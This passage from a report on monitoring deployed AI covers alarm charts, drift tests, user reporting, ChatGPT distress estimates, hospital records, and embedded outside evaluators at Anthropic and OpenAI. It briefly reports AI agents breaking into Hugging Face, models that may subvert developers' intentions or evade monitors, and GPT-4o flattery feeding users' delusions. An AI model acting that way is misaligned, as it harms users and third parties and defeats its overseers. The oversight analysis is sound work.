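| 3 | 16 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 15 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 17 | 4.7 | 12.8 |

The chart raises the alarm in week five, although no single week was extraordinary.

### Setting the limit by simulation

The limit of 10 is a compromise between false alarms and delay. To set it, an analyst simulates thousands of histories in which complaints stay at an average of 10 a week, runs the chart on each, and records how long it takes to raise a false alarm. The analyst then repeats this with an average of 15 complaints a week to see how long the chart takes to detect the increase, and adjusts the limit until both times are acceptable.

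With a limit of 10, the chart gives a false alarm about once every five and a half years and takes four or five weeks on average to detect a rise to 15. Lowering the limit to 5 cuts the delay to two or three weeks but produces a false alarm about every eight months. A rule based on a single week's count would need a threshold of 20 complaints to match the false-alarm rate of the chart with a limit of 10, and it would take eight weeks on average to detect the same rise.

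These figures depend on the Poisson model, but real complaints tend to arrive in clusters. One faulty template can produce six in an afternoon. If the variance of the weekly counts is twice what the model assumes, the chart will give a false alarm about once a year or more often. The simulation should therefore draw its weeks from the desk's own baseline where there is enough data. The expected number of complaints must also rise and fall with the number of tickets. If ten complaints are expected in a week of 2,000 tickets, fifteen should be expected in a week of 3,000, with no change in the assistant.

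Some monitoring needs a firmer guarantee than a long average wait between false alarms, for example when an alarm would halt an expensive release. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The score starts at 1, and each week the test multiplies it by the probability of that week's count if complaints average 15 a week, divided by the probability if they average 10. The test raises the alarm when the score passes 20. If the true average stays at 10, the chance of that ever happening is at most 1 in 20, however often the desk checks. For the counts in the table, the score after each of the five weeks is 0.58, 1.1, 5.1, 15 and 99, so this test also raises the alarm in week five.

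The guarantee makes the test slower to detect a rise that starts later. After twenty ordinary weeks, the score is so low that a rise to 15 would take about another twenty weeks to push it past 20, whereas the CUSUM would still need only about four. This simple form of anytime-valid test suits the weeks after a release, when the harm would be present from the start, but a CUSUM is better for a system that may go wrong at any time.

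### Tests for drift and falling performance

A hospital would like to know that a diagnostic model is failing before it harms patients, but complaints come late. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose replacing occasional manual checks with formal tests that compare data from before and after launch. They say that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

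That figure comes from approval documents for 692 devices, 62 of which had a prospective study after launch described in their documents. Manufacturers may monitor devices without mentioning it in these documents, so the true share could be higher. Hospitals seem to do more monitoring, though often only slightly more. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after deployment in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift.

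Dolin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the data can change. A model that sorts the support desk's tickets into urgent and routine could meet all of them:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs. The firm starts selling in Spain, and more tickets arrive in Spanish.
- Label shift is a change in how common each right answer is. A faulty product raises the share of urgent tickets from 5% to 15%, but urgent tickets look the same as before.
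- Concept drift is a change in the right answer for the same input. The firm shortens its refund deadline, so a refund request that used to be routine is now urgent.

A test that compares only inputs needs no labels, which makes it cheap, but it would miss the shorter deadline because the messages look the same as before. It can also give an alarm about nothing. With a million tickets in each period, a rise in the share of Spanish tickets from 10.0% to 10.1% is statistically significant (p = 0.02) and of no interest to anyone. For this reason, Dolin and colleagues follow a drift alarm with a test of whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ:

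H₀: performance before − performance after ≤ τ

H₁: performance before − performance after > τ

Suppose the sorting model was right on 90% of 2,000 tickets before launch and is right on 86% of 200 tickets now, and the desk tolerates a fall of 2 points. H₀ is that accuracy has fallen by no more than 2 points. The observed fall is 4 points, but the test doesn't reject H₀ (p = 0.21) because the later sample is so small. If the later sample had 2,000 tickets and accuracy was still 86%, the test would reject H₀ (p = 0.03).

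As written, this test can't demonstrate sustained performance, although the paper suggests it is useful for that. H₀ is the reassuring hypothesis, and a small sample will nearly always fail to reject it. In the example with 200 tickets, the true fall could be as large as 9 points. A hospital that wants evidence of safety should reverse the hypotheses, so that the model counts as degraded until the data show that any fall is smaller than τ. If the hospital collected too little data, the model would then still count as degraded.

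Accuracy can also fall for some users while the average stays the same. Suppose four fifths of tickets are in English and the rest are in Spanish. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on the English tickets and falls from 90% to 82% on the Spanish ones, the average stays at 90%. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a further test on the joint distribution of inputs and correctness, which can detect when errors move from one group to another.

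All the performance tests need correct answers for recent cases, which are expensive, slow to obtain or missing. Billing codes and early results can be used instead, but these proxies add noise and may themselves drift. In hospitals, treatment also changes the outcomes, which is the performativity problem described in the previous section.

Each test compares two periods, so running it every month brings back the problem of repeated looks. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose score averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When that period is divided into quarters, the score ranges from 0.66 to 0.74. Someone comparing the best and worst quarters would have reported a decline or an improvement, depending on which came first.

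Running several monitors multiplies the false alarms. Forty charts that each give a false alarm every five and a half years will together produce one about every seven weeks. Dolin and colleagues mention procedures that limit the share of false alarms across many monitors, but they don't develop them. They also restrict their proposal to predictive models and leave chatbots to later work. Chatbots give different answers to the same question, and there is rarely one correct answer to compare them with.

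### What people report

Tests and classifiers detect only the problems that someone thought to look for. In April 2025, OpenAI had no alert for the flattery in its updated GPT-4o model's responses. Enough users posted examples online that the company withdrew the update about a week after release. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for permanent reporting systems.

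In aggregated individual reporting, people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences with it, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns in the combined reports lead to action. The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. A hospital may learn little from one bad experience, but from forty similar ones it might learn that its AI note-taker makes mistakes whenever a patient must take a drug on a schedule.

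Existing incident databases mostly collect news events involving any AI system, so they can show roughly how often the press covers a type of failure but not how one product behaves. As far as Dai and colleagues know, no reporting system of the kind they describe is in mainstream use for AI.

One model for user reporting is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which two US health agencies run. It helped reveal that myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, appeared frequently in reports about COVID-19 vaccines. Drug regulators using such reports usually don't know how many people took a drug or how many had side effects they didn't report. So they use disproportionality analysis to check whether one complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product.

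Suppose a supplier of support assistants receives these reports.

| Reports about | False refund promise | Anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Older versions | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

(40/400) / (60/3,000) = 10% / 2% = 5

The reporting odds ratio compares odds instead of shares, (40/360) / (60/2,940), and gives 5.4. This easily meets a common screening rule in drug safety, which counts a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are at least three cases and the difference is statistically significant.

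A signal is a reason to investigate, but it can mislead when the number of replies is left out. Suppose the new version wrote 2 million replies in the period and the older versions wrote 1 million. The new version then has 20 reports of false refund promises per million replies, and the older versions have 60. By this rate the new version is better, and these promises make up a larger share of its reports only because people complain about it much less for other reasons. A supplier has the reply counts in its own logs and should always use them, but an outside body that collects reports often can't.

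Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. If a newspaper writes about the new version's refund promises and reports of them triple to 120, the ratio rises from 5 to 12.5 even though the assistant has not changed. If the newspaper instead writes about the new version's rudeness and all other reports triple to 1,080, the ratio falls to 1.8, and the refund problem drops below the screening threshold. Analysts can reduce this effect by recording both when each incident happened and when the user reported it, and by separately analysing reports that arrived before the story.

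Social media has the same problem, but worse, because people mainly share failures that are funny or outrageous. The flattery affected nearly everyone and made good screenshots, but a fault that affects a few people in a dull way may never spread. Dai and colleagues still find posts useful for spotting trends. On Reddit's ChatGPT forum, posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, and someone watching the forum could have seen this almost as it happened. But Dai and colleagues say posts can't establish how common such use was or what caused the increase.

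A low number of reports is just as hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of adverse events for 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023, a lower share than for other devices. The AI devices may be safer, or their failures may go unreported because a doctor who misses a tumour on a scan doesn't know that the software missed it too.

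The reports that do arrive may be of little use. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the FDA's database of adverse events for devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. It describes many entries as missing, inaccurate, vague or misleading, and finds no information on some of the main risks, such as training data that did not resemble the patients. A useful report about a chatbot would need at least the model version, the date and, with the user's consent, the conversation.

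### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated how many users and messages show possible signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment. It is the best-known attempt to measure a rare harm in chatbot logs.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
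| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap because one person can show more than one sign. In the suicide row, the figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that, with more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, the percentages amount to 560,000 users with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups.

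Those totals look more precise than they are. OpenAI calls the estimates initial and warns that they may change materially. It says it must accept some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The announcement doesn't give the error rates behind the estimates. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1 user in 2,000 and caught 90% of real cases, a flag rate of 0.07% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.02%, or 180,000 people instead of 560,000. If it missed more real cases, the corrected estimate would be higher.

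The time unit also matters. If the same people show signs of psychosis every week, 0.07% a week is also 0.07% a year, but if they are different people each week, it is about 3.6% a year. The weekly figure doesn't show whether a small group has lasting problems or a large group has brief crises, and the two groups would need different help.

The estimates are most useful for judging how well the model has to behave. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, a model that responds badly to 1% of them fails 12,000 people a week.

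OpenAI's observed rate of suicide planning among ChatGPT users, 0.15% in a given week, can't show whether ChatGPT makes people suicidal. We would also need to know how many of the same users would have been planning suicide that week without it. If the answer is 0.10%, ChatGPT raised the rate by half, and if it is 0.20%, ChatGPT lowered the rate by a quarter. OpenAI would observe 0.15% in either case, and also if ChatGPT had no effect and people in distress turned to it for help, as many do. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21 in which 13.1% had asked generative AI for mental health advice.

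Population figures are a poor substitute for a control group. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. This is far above the 0.15% figure for ChatGPT, but it comes from a survey of young Americans about a full year, while the ChatGPT figure is based on what users worldwide typed in a week. Such thoughts were common before ChatGPT, but the comparison is little evidence of whether its users are better or worse off than other people.

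### Looking for a trend

A series of such estimates would at least show whether the signs are becoming more common. Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* reports that Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety work at OpenAI, called the publication a "great first step" but criticised the company for giving no comparison with earlier months. Platformer hoped for updated figures within a year that would show whether changes to the model had reduced the harms.

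OpenAI estimated that the model's replies fell short of its guidelines less often than those of the GPT-5 version released on 15 August 2025. Such replies were 65% less frequent both in conversations about suicide and in those about psychosis or mania, and about 80% less frequent in those about emotional reliance. The standard for a good reply is uncertain, however, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

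In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement if the tests are realistic, but these figures don't extend the series, because they measure how the model behaves in a test rather than how many users are in distress.

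OpenAI acknowledges that a second prevalence estimate might not be comparable with the first, because its definitions and tools keep changing. A company can run its old and new classifiers side by side for several weeks and publish both results. It could also learn something about cause by randomly assigning users to one of two model versions and tracking signs of distress per user for a few months. That would show whether one version leaves people worse off than the other, but not how either compares with using no chatbot.

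### The same problem in hospital records

Doctors' notes are a source of evidence from outside the company. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. They looked for notes that mentioned AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the remaining notes. For 28 patients, or 0.013% of the 215,712, the notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse.

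Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of weekly users and of messages. The true number of cases is also likely to be higher than 28, since that count includes only cases in which a patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down.

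The dates of the cases are weak evidence of a cause. Notes on 24 of the 28 patients date from after May 2024, when GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, was released. But that period makes up more than half of the study, so about 16 of the cases would fall in it even at a constant rate. More people were also using chatbots by then, and clinicians who had read about "AI psychosis" were more likely to ask. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

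They also found that 17 of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients whose notes mentioned neutral use of AI. This might mean that people are most vulnerable early in the illness, or that clinicians ask more questions about a first episode, including about chatbots. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, describes a similar limit of individual case reports, which can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce a delusion but can't show that it did.

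### Analysing logs without reading them

Conversations about psychosis and suicide are among the most private that a company holds, so there is good reason not to let staff browse them. Privacy-preserving log analysis tries to find patterns without showing anyone the individual conversations. Anthropic's system, Clio, groups similar conversations into clusters and then has Claude label each cluster. An analyst can learn that a cluster of users is asking about medication doses without opening anyone's chat. As Dai and colleagues point out, the aim is to find uses nobody thought to look for, which a classifier with a fixed list of harms can't do.

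Privacy protections make rare harms harder to find. One common safeguard is to hide any cluster with fewer than a set number of people, because a description of a tiny group could identify its members. If the minimum is 1,000 people, a new failure that affects 300 will be hidden or merged into a larger cluster with a general label. Another safeguard, differential privacy, adds random noise to each count so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. At a strict setting (a privacy parameter of 0.1, with each person counted once), the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which hardly affects a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 20 unreliable.

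A company can partly get around this by using clustering to help decide what to look for among common uses, and then a classifier to count the rare and serious cases. It can let a few trained reviewers read a small sample of the classifier's flags under strict rules, because without any human reading it cannot estimate the classifier's errors.

Harm that develops over many conversations is harder to detect. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, and others who sleep badly, use the chatbot compulsively or withdraw from people even though nothing overtly unsafe appears in the conversation. Graders that label one reply at a time can't detect such a drift, and neither can a system that doesn't link a person's conversations. Linking them would help, but users would lose some privacy. A company could limit that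 loss by computing a few measures on each account, such as hours of use at night, and releasing only totals.

Some people are missing from the analysis, such as the business users Williams and colleagues excluded. In the logs, a user who gets worse and moves to another company's chatbot looks the same as one who recovered and no longer needs it. The logs contain what people typed, so a company learns what happened to them afterwards only if they come back and mention it.

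Outsiders can check little of this. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the public's ignorance about AI and mental health on the deliberate opacity of large technology companies. Doctors know which patients became ill, but patients who mention using a chatbot may not reveal what they said to it. Bergson and colleagues therefore call for prospective studies that include chat logs. If patients agreed to share their conversations, researchers could establish whether the delusion or the heavy chatbot use came first, which they can't do from company logs or hospital notes alone.

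## Who does the monitoring and what they can demand

A chart that shows rising harm is useless if nobody has to look at it. Support desk complaints might pass the alarm limit in week five, but nobody looks at them until the quarterly review, when the manager who bought the assistant dismisses them as noise. Rao and colleagues list who should do the monitoring among the field's open questions.

A designated monitor is a person or body that an organisation names in advance to watch a deployment. Its usefulness depends on four properties:

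- independence from the people who gain from the release
- access to the data
- a duty to look at set times
- power to stop the system, or to take the matter to someone who can

A quality manager who reads every complaint but reports to the person who chose the assistant has access to information and perhaps the power to act on it. She lacks independence, so she may hesitate to use whatever power she has.

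### The monitoring board of a clinical trial

Medicine has a well-tested version of this role, the data and safety monitoring board. Many large trials have one, made up of a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. Before the trial starts, the board agrees on a charter that sets when it will meet and how large a difference between groups would justify stopping. At each meeting, a statistician shows the members each group's results in a closed session. The company or institute running the trial normally doesn't see these interim results, so it can't act on them.

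The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, gave 16,608 women either hormones (oestrogen plus progestin) or a placebo. Observational studies had suggested that hormones protected women against heart disease, probably in part because healthier women were more likely to take them. In May 2002, after an average of 5.2 of the planned 8.5 years, the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping. In the published results, 166 of the 8,506 women on hormones had invasive breast cancer, compared with 124 of the 8,102 on placebo. Women on hormones also had more heart disease, contrary to what the observational studies had suggested.

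The board could only make recommendations. In most trials, the sponsor makes the final decision, but if it continued against the board's advice, it would have to explain why to regulators and ethics committees. A monitor that cannot stop the work itself can therefore still have power, as long as someone with authority reads its recommendations.

### What the board loses without a comparison

Much of this carries over to an AI deployment. A firm can write a charter, exclude people with a stake and set meeting dates in advance. But the board relies mainly on a table comparing harms in each group, and when everybody has the system, there is no second group to compare.

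Suppose a board oversees a companion chatbot and learns that 30 of its users entered psychiatric hospital last month. If the board expected 20 admissions without the chatbot, the chance of seeing 30 or more is about 2%, and it should be worried. If it expected 25, the chance is 18%. Both expectations could be defensible, since users may be lonelier or younger than the general population and nobody knows by how much. In a trial, the expected number comes from the placebo group, with some sampling error. Without a control group, the board has to choose a number or a range, and it should do so before launch, as it should with the alarm limits.

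Unlike the sponsor of a blinded trial, a developer sees its own logs before any outside monitor does. It can then change the product or the definition of a harm before the monitor's next meeting, whereas a drug normally stays the same throughout a trial. The charter therefore has to give the monitor the version history and a say in any change to the outcome measures. It also needs a rule for renewing the monitor's term, because a deployment has no planned end date.

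### What each candidate can see

A board can rarely get all the relevant data on an AI deployment from one party. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an analysis for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, maps which parties hold which information. It distinguishes between hosts (cloud companies and model developers), application providers, users and affected people, and separates information on who uses AI, how they use it, and what harm results. The table applies this map to five possible monitors.

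| Candidate | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Conversations, model versions, flags for misuse | What happened to people afterwards |
| Organisation deploying the system | Solved tickets, complaints, staff experience | Training records and failures at other customers |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Internal models and records within an agreed scope | Anything outside that scope, often including customer data |
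| Regulator | Incident reports and documents it can compel | Routine data on who uses which system |
| Users and affected people | Their own experience | Other people's cases, and sometimes the knowledge that AI was involved |

Some of the gaps exist because companies won't share information. Hosts are reluctant to disclose which businesses use their models, citing competition and privacy. Stein and Dunlop compare this with payments, where card companies continuously send anonymised data to the UK's Office for National Statistics. Other gaps exist because no one has paid for a study. Most companies have data they could disclose, such as usage records, but lack data that requires an assessment, such as effects on employment. A law that forces a developer to disclose the data it has would close only the first kind of gap.

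At the support desk, the supplier has the assistant's drafts, the support staff know which tickets they reopened, and the customer knows whether the refund arrived. A monitor has to link information from all three to find out how often a false promise cost somebody money.

### Independence, duty and power

The candidates differ as much on the other properties.

| Candidate | Independence | Duty to look | Power |
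|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | Weak, since its employer gains from the release | Mostly the company's own policy | Can change or withdraw the model if management agrees |
| Organisation deploying the system | Partial, since it chose and paid for the system | Its own policy, or law for some uses | Can stop its own use |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Depends on funding and other business | Lasts as long as the agreement | Can publish, within limits |
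| Regulator | Strong towards the company, less so towards politicians | Often begins with a report or scandal | Can investigate, order changes or sue |
| Users and affected people | Strong | None | Can complain or leave |

No candidate is strong on all four, so it makes sense to divide the work. The developer's team has to do the daily monitoring because nobody else has the data in time. Stein and Dunlop recommend that companies make a senior employee, with a dedicated support team, accountable for it. Someone outside the company then needs to check what the developer's team looked at and what it ignored.

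The support desk can do this with few resources. It could name the head of its complaints department, who has no part in buying software, and send her the complaint chart and a random sample of replies every Monday. She would still work for the company, but she would not report to the person whose project she might stop. She could switch off refund drafts for a week on her own authority, and only the managing director could overrule her, in writing.

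### What the law requires

Outside a contract, a monitor can demand only what the law provides. The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties, though most apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores people's credit. A customer support assistant would normally fall outside that category.

A provider of a high-risk system must have a post-market monitoring plan and collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it, follow the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities. It must also suspend use, which monitoring rules rarely require.

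Providers must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

The duty to report begins when the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider must therefore judge what would have happened without the system, and it has a stake in the answer. This works tolerably well when a machine injures someone, but badly when the harm is spread thinly, as when a hiring tool slightly lowers every applicant's chance of an interview. Only the analysis in the monitoring plan could reveal that kind of harm, and only if the plan includes a comparison.

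These rules were due to start applying to high-risk systems in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that they will now apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. Until then, an employer that wants a monitoring plan from its supplier will usually have to negotiate one. Separately, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

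American state laws focus on catastrophic risks from the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Such reports direct regulators to problems that companies have already found.

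Audits could find problems that the developer missed. Illinois has taken up audits in SB 315, and California a registry of auditors. An audit requirement can create a duty to check for problems at set times, which voluntary schemes lack. A registry can protect auditors' independence if it excludes firms that do other business with the developer. Neither measure would by itself let an auditor halt a release.

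Regulators can act without any of these rules, but they usually act late. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". One was the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### The promises of September 2026

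The same attack led the companies to make promises of their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that outside evaluators should work inside the company and publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that the accord contains nothing on how reviewers should work.

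Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators need to work inside the company. It says that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may run a model internally for months before the public sees it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, and a tester who receives only the model can't see those procedures.

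Anthropic and OpenAI have both started working with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced employee-like access for METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations.

| Evaluator | Company | Task |
|---|---|---|
| METR, six staff | Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
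| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Apollo Research, six staff for four months | OpenAI | Check whether models subvert their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and stress-test the monitors |
| Transluce, six weeks on site | OpenAI | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour |
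| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic has also named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an evaluator, but the terms of that work are less settled.

METR is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access but similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, need approval to publish.

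OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms, since an employee can normally ask a colleague a question without permission.

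Both programmes give evaluators weaker duties and powers than a trial's monitoring board has. Apollo's and Transluce's engagements have fixed lengths. Evaluators can warn the company and then the public, but nothing in the announced terms lets them halt a training run or a release.

These programmes also don't cover most of the deployments discussed in this report. OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use. METR can't access customer data at Anthropic, so it can't sample conversations to estimate how often Claude encourages a delusion, let alone find out whether users end up worse off. The programmes are a reasonable response to agents that attack other companies, but nobody has yet been designated to monitor the effects of chatbots on the public.

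### What outside access has found

METR's November work on Anthropic is so far the best evidence that an outsider with deep access reaches different conclusions. The work began before the September promises and is part of a separate project. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data, interviewed employees, and compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

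In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's own team had all the data METR had, and more. METR contributed a review by people who didn't have to live with the consequences of saying that the threshold had been passed.

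### Trade secrets

The companies' main objection to outside evaluators is that they learn information competitors would pay for. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October, though Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions. One contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The parties also discussed having company employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from serving two labs at once.

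The security worry is reasonable, because evaluators are small organisations and attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Redaction protects secrets, but as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed, the evidence that would most help a competitor may also be the evidence that matters most for judging the risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that explaining what drives the speed-up in AI development would give others a roadmap and so increase the risk METR worries about.

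That argument may be correct for this case, but a company could use it for almost any finding about dangerous capabilities. The best safeguard so far is a right to say what evidence had to be left out. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such terms "meta-transparency" rights, and OpenAI has agreed to them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

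Medical monitoring boards also keep some information confidential, and few people object because the full results normally come out when the trial ends. Redactions could similarly have an end date. Details of a training method may lose most of their value within two years, but it will still matter whether the evaluator judged them correctly.

### Capture

A monitor that depends on the company it monitors may soften its findings without being asked. Companies choose which evaluators get access, and Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for it. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, stood by their findings but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

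Financial ties create a plainer conflict of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work and that the two already run a joint business group. Evaluators have argued against this kind of tie in an open letter. METR accepts donations but no payment for its assessments. However, KSL reports that companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research.

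Employees can also be captured or frightened. OpenAI dismissed three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less as a result. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter asking for protection from retaliation and independent control of findings.

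These conflicts are good reasons to change who selects and pays the outside monitor, but not to rely instead on the developer's own team, which has the same conflicts in a stronger form. If a public body assigned evaluators and paid them from a levy on developers, the company would no longer choose them or pay them directly. Evaluators would still want to be invited back by the people they work beside every day, so assignments should rotate.

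### Privacy

External monitoring of released chatbots conflicts with users' privacy because the evidence consists of private conversations. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom, especially where governments are becoming more authoritarian. They mention that usage monitoring could be restricted to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries, where the logs contain fewer personal disclosures.

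That restriction would leave out the mental health harms that logs have revealed. To study those, an outside monitor could work inside the company, choose the questions and the sample, and take out only totals. This would intrude little more on users' privacy, because the company already holds the conversations, whereas giving a regulator copies would be a much greater threat.

### Cost

Embedded evaluation is expensive and needs years of funding. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, which also have to cover its research. Few evaluators can raise that much, and a hospital or a support desk can't hire an embedded evaluator at all. For ordinary deployments, the realistic outside check is a short audit of the monitoring plan and a sample of the records.

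Money also limits what evaluators can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice behind them.

He is right about documents and meetings, which a small team can't sample sensibly until it knows which ones matter. For transcripts, six people can do more than he suggests. If they spend half of a four-month stay reading at two minutes a transcript, they get through about 60,000. If a random sample of that size contains no examples of the failure they are looking for, the rule of three gives a rate below 1 in 20,000 transcripts, assuming that they would recognise the failure. This limit doesn't depend on how many millions of transcripts the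 company has.

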